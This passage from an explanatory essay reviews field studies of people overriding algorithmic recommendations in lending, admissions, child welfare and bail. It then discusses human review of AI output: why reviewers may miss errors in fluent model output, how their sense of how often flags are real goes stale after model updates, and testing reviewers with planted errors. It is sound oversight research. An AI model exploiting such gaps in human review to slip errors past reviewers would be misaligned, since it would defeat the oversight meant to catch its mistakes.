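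The evaluators' disagreement mainly helped creditworthy applicants whom the algorithm would have turned down. Lu says that it reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. A small increase in defaults could have gone undetected, so a lender would need to keep monitoring both wrongful rejections and defaults.

A related experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?*, which shares two authors with this one, found a benefit under narrower conditions. Evaluators at a large Asian microloan company did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only extensive information or only the algorithm's explanations. When they had both, they achieved a lower default rate than the algorithm alone. The explanations seem to have prompted them to connect details they had previously overlooked. This fits the laboratory finding that people need their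 own evidence to check an AI system against.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined small-business lending. Loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they collected and used more "soft" information, such as impressions of a business that do not appear in its accounts. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Incentives could distort AI oversight in the same way, for instance if a company pays reviewers by the number of outputs they approve.

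### When models disagree about almost everyone

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which algorithm's recommendation evaluators see when another algorithm might have recommended something else. At a selective US university, they built two models to predict admission, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate and scored each applicant from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

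The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. Since about 4% of these applicants were admitted, a rise of 1.1 points would still be a substantial advantage.

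The officers never learned that the models disagreed, so the experiment does not test a dissent report. It suggests that a hidden disagreement may do little damage when experts treat a score as one input among many. It also shows that a report could easily produce too many flags. Flagging every difference would have marked 14,305 applications, and flagging only gaps of three points or more would have marked about 4,050, or 21%, which is still a lot of extra reading.

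Other field studies show that professionals who override an algorithm can bring in prejudice as well as knowledge. According to Lee and colleagues, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screening calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. By contrast, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommended default more often to impose harsher bail conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

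### How AI oversight differs from these jobs

Reviewers of AI output, like doctors and programmers, deal with rare errors and frequent interruptions. But a doctor who overrides a drug warning often has information about the patient that the software lacks, which is one reason many overrides are correct. Someone reviewing code or research from a strong AI model may have less relevant knowledge than the model, and so less basis for deciding which flags to dismiss.

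The contradictions that helped the loan evaluators may also be harder to find in a language model's output. The loan algorithm's rationale was a set of signals, and evaluators could see when those signals conflicted. A language model's fluent argument may show no inconsistency unless the report also includes the evidence behind it or a second model's answer.

Reviewers also need time to learn how often flags point to real problems, and AI developers change their models every few months. A reviewer who has learned that one flag in twelve is real may keep assuming that after an update changes the rate. Lenders get one-sided feedback too, since they usually don't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

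Unlike hospitals, AI teams can safely test reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did. Five planted errors a day would give about 100 in a working month, enough to tell a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% apart from chance variation. Teams would detect the fall long before they could by counting dismissed flags. They would have to tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, so that nobody acts on a false output.
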